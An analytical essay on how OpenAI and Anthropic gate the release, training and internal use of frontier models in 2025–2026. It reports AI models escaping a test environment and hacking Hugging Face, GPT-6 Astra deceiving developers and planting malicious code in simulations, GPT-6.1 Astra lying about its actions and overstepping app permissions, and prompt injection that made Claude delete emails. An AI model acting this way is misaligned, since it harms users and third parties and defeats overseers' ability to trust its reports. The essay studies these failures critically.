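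Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. The old limit already applied to a model's score after safeguards, so the change is smaller than it sounds, but OpenAI did replace a fixed ceiling with a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's clearer structure but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work.

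OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a category, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the problems it causes need a response from society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond but did not think this excused the company. The first version's top level for persuasion had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Nine days after OpenAI published the new version, it began rolling out the GPT-4o update that flattered users, a behavior none of the three remaining categories covered.

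In 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. It restores some of what the 2025 version left out, including harmful manipulation, and covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also has three tiers for loss of control. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, but commits to withholding any model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

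Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version as of November 9, so the 2025 version apparently still applies.

### Who can approve or stop a release

A review starts when OpenAI plans a release that could plausibly cross a threshold and raise risks it has not already dealt with. This includes every frontier model meant for the public, as well as major new agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) that only employees will use. Significant new features on an existing model can also trigger a review, but the framework does not mention growth in the number of users.

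OpenAI first runs automated tests of what the model can do, using a version that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report on the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the reports. It can recommend a release, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions.

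The group's recommendation is not binding. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes every final decision and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster", according to the framework. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's advice, which makes it harder to overrule the group quietly. On paper, the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft was stronger, because its approval was required for release.

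The main check on the chief executive is the board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The 2025 framework also lets the board reverse a decision by the chief executive.

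On paper, then, the committee's decision to block a release is binding. Its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say in 2025 whether it had ever halted one, so outsiders can't tell how readily it would use this power. The committee also has to learn of a problem in time to act. OpenAI's directors had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and although the framework promises the committee "visibility into processes", it does not require the chief executive to notify the committee before each launch.

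Accounts also differ on who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, so it matters greatly whether Jain's office combines their findings.

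### The clause about rivals

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one, which is broadly right but leaves out most of these conditions.

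Like Google's allowance for rivals' models, the clause makes some sense for deliberate misuse, since a criminal may already be able to get the same help elsewhere. Strict safeguards also inconvenience honest customers, and if those customers leave for a less careful company, their leaving does not make anyone safer. A company under this pressure might lower its standards anyway, and the clause would at least require OpenAI to admit it.

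But OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a lot and still follow the rule that it must stay stricter than its rival. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 70 percent. OpenAI could go down to 75 percent and still be stricter, while answering five times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk should prevent this unless nearly all the people making those requests would otherwise have gone to the rival, but OpenAI itself estimates how many would have.

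The argument is much weaker for harm that a model does on its own. An attacker whom one company turns away may use another company's model, so the harms from the two releases partly overlap. But if two companies each release an agent that breaks into systems without permission, the public suffers the break-ins of both.

OpenAI has now rated one model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical. In its announcement before the release, OpenAI argued that the model's safeguards were sufficient, and it did not use this clause.

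### The July incident and the pauses in training

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so staff could measure their full hacking ability. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. No review before public release could have prevented this, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them.

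OpenAI responded by slowing down its training. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and expand monitoring, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

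The new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert involves a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers, which is a lot for a company that is often short of computing power.

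Meanwhile, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It confirmed that rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on August 28, and by September 1 it had also judged Astra safe enough to release.

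OpenAI had several results to support that judgment. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, based on the July incident, that gave a model a very hard task and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" but still planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

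It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In the 2025 text, the company said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI delayed much of its work but continued some Astra training under stricter controls. The new safeguards described in the August and September posts may satisfy the rule, but OpenAI was writing the standard while deciding whether its own model met it.

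OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in September, according to a September 27 Guardian report about rogue AI agents. The next day, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would amount to safety cases, which Google already requires before it releases a model at a Critical Capability Level. OpenAI's proposal would apply earlier, during training, the stage at which the July incident happened.

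### What British testers found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its report on the new model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on September 3. On September 28, Britain's AI Security Institute released findings that were much less reassuring. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes the institute as finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out "a range of unsanctioned attack activities" in simulations, and did so more often than previous OpenAI models. It created false identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use.

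These findings don't contradict OpenAI's test results, because the two organizations tested different situations. By the rule of three, even 100 traps without a failure would leave a possible failure rate of up to 3 percent in traps of that kind. They would provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves in a simulation where it deals with developers. OpenAI had conceded much of this on September 9, when it amended the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

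GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in the real world. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real. Test awareness also weakens OpenAI's evidence, since a model may avoid a trap only because it detects one.

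The institute published its findings more than three weeks after the system card, when customers were already using the model. The findings could help OpenAI improve later versions but came too late to inform the public before the launch.

### Why OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day as the British report, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says people had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. According to Jain, the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

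GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely than its predecessors to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task, for instance by using apps without permission. It was also more prone to deception, including about its own actions. An assistant with both problems, asked to reschedule a meeting, might read the user's private email to find a free hour, then report that it looked only at the calendar.

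Each fault makes the other more dangerous, because users often learn what an agent did from the agent's own report. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent oversteps in 1 of every 200 tasks and hides it in a tenth of those cases. The user then misses one violation in every 2,000 tasks. If both rates double, the user misses one in every 500, four times as many. OpenAI's monitors might catch some of these violations, but the company describes monitoring as a second layer of defense that cannot replace a well-behaved model.

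None of the Preparedness Framework's three main categories covers deception or overstepping. The framework mentions deception under "Undermining Safeguards", one of several research categories that OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against people's intentions. One way to meet this requirement is to show that the model has "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception. Poor alignment scores would make that hard to show for a successor to GPT-6 Astra, which already had Critical hacking abilities. The framework therefore gave OpenAI grounds to refuse the release, but it set no alignment score that would have required OpenAI to do so.

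After the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds to block a launch. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of the company doing so. The decision was probably easier than it would have been for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had measured the problem and still had a strong new model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only a few weeks earlier.

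Jain explained the decision in public, but Jackson does not say who first raised the problem or made the final choice. Under the framework, the choice belonged to Sam Altman or someone he had designated. Jackson also mentions no action by the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's leaders are willing to stop a model, but not that anyone else at the company could have stopped it against their wishes.

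### Delayed or scrapped

News outlets described the decision differently. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model did not meet safety standards. *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) says that GPT-6.1 "likely faces delays".

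"Scrapped" is accurate for this particular model, and "delayed" fairly describes the wait for a better Astra. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model, the result of the first and largest stage of training, to create future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. It also kept the 6.1 version number for other models, and by early November it had released GPT-6.1 Sol and published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra.

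OpenAI skipped GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for a new Astra than under the October plan. If OpenAI followed the plan it had described in September, GPT-6.2 Astra has the same base as the canceled model and differs mainly in its later training and safeguards. The most useful evidence on whether the faults are gone would be scores for GPT-6 Astra, the canceled model and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests of deception and overstepping, along with a repeat of the British simulations.

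### Reactions to the decision

Jackson, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, thought OpenAI deserved "a fair bit of credit" but found it very worrying that the company was making the decision at all. He objected that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models during testing and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. More generally, he argued that no private company should decide whether its own model is safe enough, because each has a strong financial reason to offer the best model on the market.

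The cancellation did hurt OpenAI. It came the day before DevDay, the company's event for developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected skeptics to dismiss the decision as a stunt to make the model seem powerful, but he noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Such a stunt would also be an odd way to advertise an agent, since businesses are unlikely to give their passwords to a product known for exceeding its instructions and lying.

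His objection that the process is voluntary is harder to answer. OpenAI could choose differently next time, and a competitor might use the delay to get ahead. The company publishes its general procedure, but the 2025 framework sets no passing score for deception or overstepping. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether OpenAI has released other models that barely passed.

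OpenAI agrees with part of this criticism. In its paper on democratic governance, it asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release and to support independent assessments. These measures would improve the evidence about a model's safety, but Jackson also wants governments to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company might still be free to release a model after a government laboratory had found serious faults in it.

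David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the second claim, but it is weaker evidence of how people at the company treat safety work in general. Robinson's job gave him a good view of that work, though one person's judgment can't establish how common the problems were.

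In November the company announced a pilot program to let more outsiders see such work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the assessors can publish unwelcome findings promptly, OpenAI will find it harder to release a model like GPT-6.1 Astra without explaining why.

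## Anthropic: agents released as previews and models held back

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company makes the Claude models. It has used the word "preview" both for tools it wanted many people to try and for a model it wanted to keep from the public. Claude Code, its programming agent, began as a research preview in February 2025 and became generally available within three months. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to organizations it had picked. In November 2026 the company said it had also held back models at three points between training and sale.

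### Claude Code's three months as a preview

Claude Code runs in a terminal, the window where people type commands to a computer. It can read and change a project's files and run tests, working through a task over many steps. Anthropic's staff used it first. On February 24, 2025, the company released it as a limited research preview to learn how developers used Claude for coding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind the tool, came out the same day.

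Claude Code became generally available on May 22, after 87 days in preview. By September, Anthropic said the tool's annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was more than $500 million. That figure passed $1 billion in November and $2.5 billion by February 2026.

Programmers were a sensible first audience because most of them can read the code an agent writes, and they usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo a bad change. Claude Code also asked for permission by default before it edited a file or ran a command that could change something. This safeguard weakens with use, because someone who has approved fifty harmless requests is less likely to read the next one.

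Anthropic could learn little from the preview about people who meant harm. Their victims, like the pedestrians around Tesla's beta cars, had not agreed to take the risk. In August 2025 the company reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. The next month it detected a campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had told Claude they were doing defensive security tests, and they broke into a small number of the targets.

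That spring, Anthropic carried out a serious safety review of a model, Claude Opus 4, rather than of Claude Code. It launched the model on the day Claude Code became generally available, with stricter protections against help with weapons because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's written rules tied such reviews to what a model could do, so Claude Code's growth from a limited preview to half a billion dollars in annualized revenue did not require another review unless the model inside it changed enough.

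### Claude for Chrome and hidden instructions

Anthropic was much more cautious with Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in a user's browser. On August 26, 2025, it opened a research preview to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, which costs at least $100 a month, and started a waitlist for others.

The main danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent reading it obeys them instead of the user. In one of Anthropic's tests, the user asked Claude to deal with an inbox containing an email that claimed the user needed to delete messages for security reasons. Claude deleted them without checking.

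Anthropic published its test results when it launched the preview. In 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, the new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6 percent to 11.2 percent. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people cannot see, they cut it from 35.7 percent to zero. The safeguards included a block on financial and some other high-risk sites, and filters that looked for suspicious instructions. Users also chose which sites Claude could visit, and Claude asked them before it bought something or shared personal data.

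An 11.2 percent rate is still high for software that can read someone's email. If each attack independently had that chance of success, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one of ten attacks on a user's agent would succeed. Anthropic said that before widening access, it wanted to cover more kinds of attack and bring the rates much closer to zero, but it did not say how close.

In November 2025 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.5, with new safeguards, had cut the attack success rate to about 1 percent against an automated attacker that combined several techniques. It then opened the extension to everyone on the Max plan, and in December to all paying subscribers. The two tests were different, so the fall from 11.2 to 1 percent is only a rough measure of progress. Anthropic warned that 1 percent was still a meaningful risk. If 100,000 agents read the same hostile page,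 an attack with that success rate would take over about 1,000 of them.

This was a better release gate than most of those in earlier sections. The plan to admit more users prompted the review, and the tests measured the specific danger that had kept the audience small. By contrast, OpenAI had published no new violation rate when it dropped the waitlist for DALL·E 2. But Anthropic designed the tests, judged the results and set no passing score in advance, so under more time pressure it could have decided that 3 percent was close enough to zero.

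### Why Claude Mythos Preview went only to defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model could also write working attacks that exploited such flaws. A public release would have given this ability to criminals and to the people who repair the software on the same day.

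Anthropic instead offered the model through a program called Project Glasswing. It chose the members, which included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019 because of what people might do with it. Anthropic had firmer grounds for holding back its model, since it could point to real flaws that software makers could check and fix. Its choice of recipients is easier to criticize, because Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might never have made the list. Still, billions of people use software from these companies, and a neutral body would probably have picked most of them too.

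Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main rules on catastrophic risk. This implies that the rules would have allowed Anthropic to sell the model to everyone.

In June, Anthropic widened access by releasing Claude Fable, a version with safeguards, to the public. *AISN #75*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, notes that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the same model without safeguards, too great a hacking risk for public release. The newsletter argued that Fable could also threaten national security if users could easily get around its safeguards. The US government soon restricted Fable.

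Anthropic used the same arrangement on November 9 for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Project Glasswing had protected the public by limiting who could use the model. With Fable, Anthropic depends mostly on filters that recognize dangerous requests, so a weakness in the filters matters much more than it did in April.

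### How the Responsible Scaling Policy works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic first considers whether its models have reached certain thresholds. For each threshold, the policy sets out separately what the company plans to do and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

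| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its present filters, red teaming and security controls, or improve them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Ability to replace the few experts who can develop new weapons of this kind | Extend equally strong protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much tighter security |
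| Heavy reliance on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Full automation or dramatic acceleration of research, starting with AI research | Attempt ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | A strong argument that even state-backed attackers, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

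None of these thresholds is about hacking as such, which helps explain why the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

The last threshold has the most exact definition, and a model can reach it in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold a year, their combined gain would be ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one, because these gains multiply.

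Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and grades its own progress. It describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal was to find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. The company built an automated system for this and declared the goal complete on October 6, almost three months early.

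Anthropic then compiles the evidence in a Risk Report, which covers what its models can do, how they might cause harm, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on sabotage on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also describes a review that takes place before a model is used inside the company, and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model's review of a report on its own trustworthiness can help find errors, but it is poor evidence of whether the model is trustworthy.

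Outside experts review some of the reports. For highly capable models, the policy calls for at least one reviewer who is experienced and candid and has no stake in the result. Anthropic's leaders then make the decision. They must explain their reasoning publicly, but they don't have to stop if a model falls short of the industry recommendations.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Earlier versions did contain such an obligation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 on February 24, it presented the changes as a response to what it had learned over more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

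The main reason, according to version 3.4, is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy. However, Anthropic gave up the promise before it faced this situation, which the policy says "has not yet arisen".

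Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both conditions leave much to its own judgment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so whether Anthropic is ahead may often be debatable. The company also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. PC Gamer summarized the change as replacing a promise to stop training at certain danger thresholds with promises of safeguards and published evaluations.

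Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the industry for the race that Anthropic cited. He argued that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Anthropic can partly answer this criticism, because Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to keep states from regulating AI.

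The company's reasoning is also somewhat at odds with its stated reason for existing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented staff and customers, and rivals then copy those practices. If rivals do copy Anthropic, its pauses should have some influence on them too, and if they don't, the case for building dangerous models to set a good example is much weaker. Anthropic could reply that competitors will copy a published test or a security measure but not a delay that costs them sales. That is plausible, but it means that the race to the top works least well for the precautions that cost the most revenue.

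An argument for the rewrite is that a company might well break an absolute promise if keeping it became too difficult, and that admitting this in advance is more honest. Governments and customers can then plan for what the company is likely to do. But the old promise had the advantage of giving Anthropic's critics, including its own staff, a clear rule to point to if the company went ahead without adequate safeguards. Now they have to dispute its judgment about risks, benefits and competitors.

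### Three measures in one essay

Nine months after dropping the promise to delay, Anthropic announced that it had delayed something anyway. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026. Many news reports described a single pause, but he lists three measures:

- **General releases.** Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches. The pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, because they were not yet good enough for more capable models.
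- **Internal use.** Anthropic delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company. It limited what staff could do with the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- **Training.** Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

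*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the passages on releases and internal use but describes all three measures as a six-week delay of one model's release. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph about training, which shows that the six weeks apply to a model Anthropic has not begun to pretrain.

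Anthropic had released its newest public model, Fable 5.2, on November 9, three weeks before the essay. That model was already on sale, and the pause on general releases applied only to new models. A reader who saw only that Anthropic was pausing "its latest AI model" could easily have thought the pause covered Fable 5.2.

The pause on releases comes closest to an ordinary release gate, because Anthropic imposed it over weak filters and will lift it when they improve. Anthropic had finished its automated system for attacking filters only in October, and it may have judged its filters more harshly because it had become better at breaking them. However, it compared that system with human testers only on biological weapons, and Amodei does not say in the passage what kind of misuse the filters missed. He also does not say what score the filters must reach.

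The limit on internal use addresses harm a model can do before release, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July. Anthropic had a similar problem that month, when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. After that incident and another, Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in September. But Lotz (2026) reports that no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the November delay.

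### How much the training delay costs

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Their work includes finding and fixing security flaws, setting up highly restricted computers for sensitive models and cleaning training data, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

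But smaller research projects continued. Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that they would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, then train a better model when the large run starts.

Eli Lifland tried to estimate the net effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer pause in AI research. Using its model, the group estimates that the six weeks will delay dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the time Anthropic gave up. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The exact number deserves little confidence because it depends on many guesses about how AI research will speed up. The conclusion that the delay will be shorter than six weeks is still convincing,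 because postponing one stage of work delays later stages by less if people keep working on the rest.

The estimate also does not measure what Anthropic said the delay was for. If the company uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive just as soon. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters that separate Fable from Mythos.

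Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, raised a different doubt. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway, so the "delay" would be part of its normal cycle. Jacob Young replied that Amodei had announced the delay so publicly that someone inside would probably expose a trick. RogerDearnaley separately pointed out that the company was also taking other expensive steps, such as moving researchers to safety work. Both points make a purely cosmetic delay less likely, but they don't show when Anthropic would otherwise have started the run.

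Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and its shares opened roughly 7 percent higher after the announcement. Rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had also been spreading that weekend, so the rise does not prove that the delay cost the company little. It does suggest that caution did not immediately hurt the share price, and that a safety announcement may even be good for business.

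Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to improve the next generation. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule as AI research accelerated, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay, because the rule applies again each time the company trains a much better model. The rule is also easier to check than a judgment about whether safeguards are good enough, because the length of the wait is fixed, although Anthropic decides which models count.

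### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators about as much access as its employees have. He pointed out that the company's model cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete.

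METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, was the first evaluator to move into Anthropic's offices. By mid-October, six of its employees were working there with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

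Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove sensitive details before publishing. Reports seem to conflict because Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasizes Anthropic's power to require removals. METR's first publications under the arrangement show how the two rules work together.

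METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made deletions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it.

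METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed by then. The disagreement is useful because a company that misses an early warning may prepare too late for the real threshold. However, METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15.

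Accenture's independence is less clear. It helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting the technology. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see and no settled way to pay them. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

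The evaluators can inspect, question and report, but Anthropic makes the release decision and writes that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

### Who can end the pause

Anthropic chose when to start all three measures and what would count as enough progress. It can extend the training delay beyond January, as Amodei has said it will if necessary, or end it on time with the work unfinished. It will also decide when the filters are good enough to resume general releases. The company now answers to public shareholders, and the longer it goes without releasing a new model, the more reason customers have to try a competitor's.

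Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the lack of an outside decider. He also argues that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence while encouraging others to be careful, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He says the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. More than 100 protesters made a similar complaint outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable successors.

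Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. But he proposes laws that would let the government block releases and training.

Until such laws exist, the evaluators could at least make the pause easier to verify. METR's staff could find out whether Anthropic had started the large training run, which would settle Archimedes's doubt about the schedule. They could also test the filters before general releases resume and publish the result without details that would help an attacker. Neither step would give them a veto, but Anthropic would have to explain a decision to resume if evaluators it had invited had found the filters too weak.

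## Government tests and legal duties

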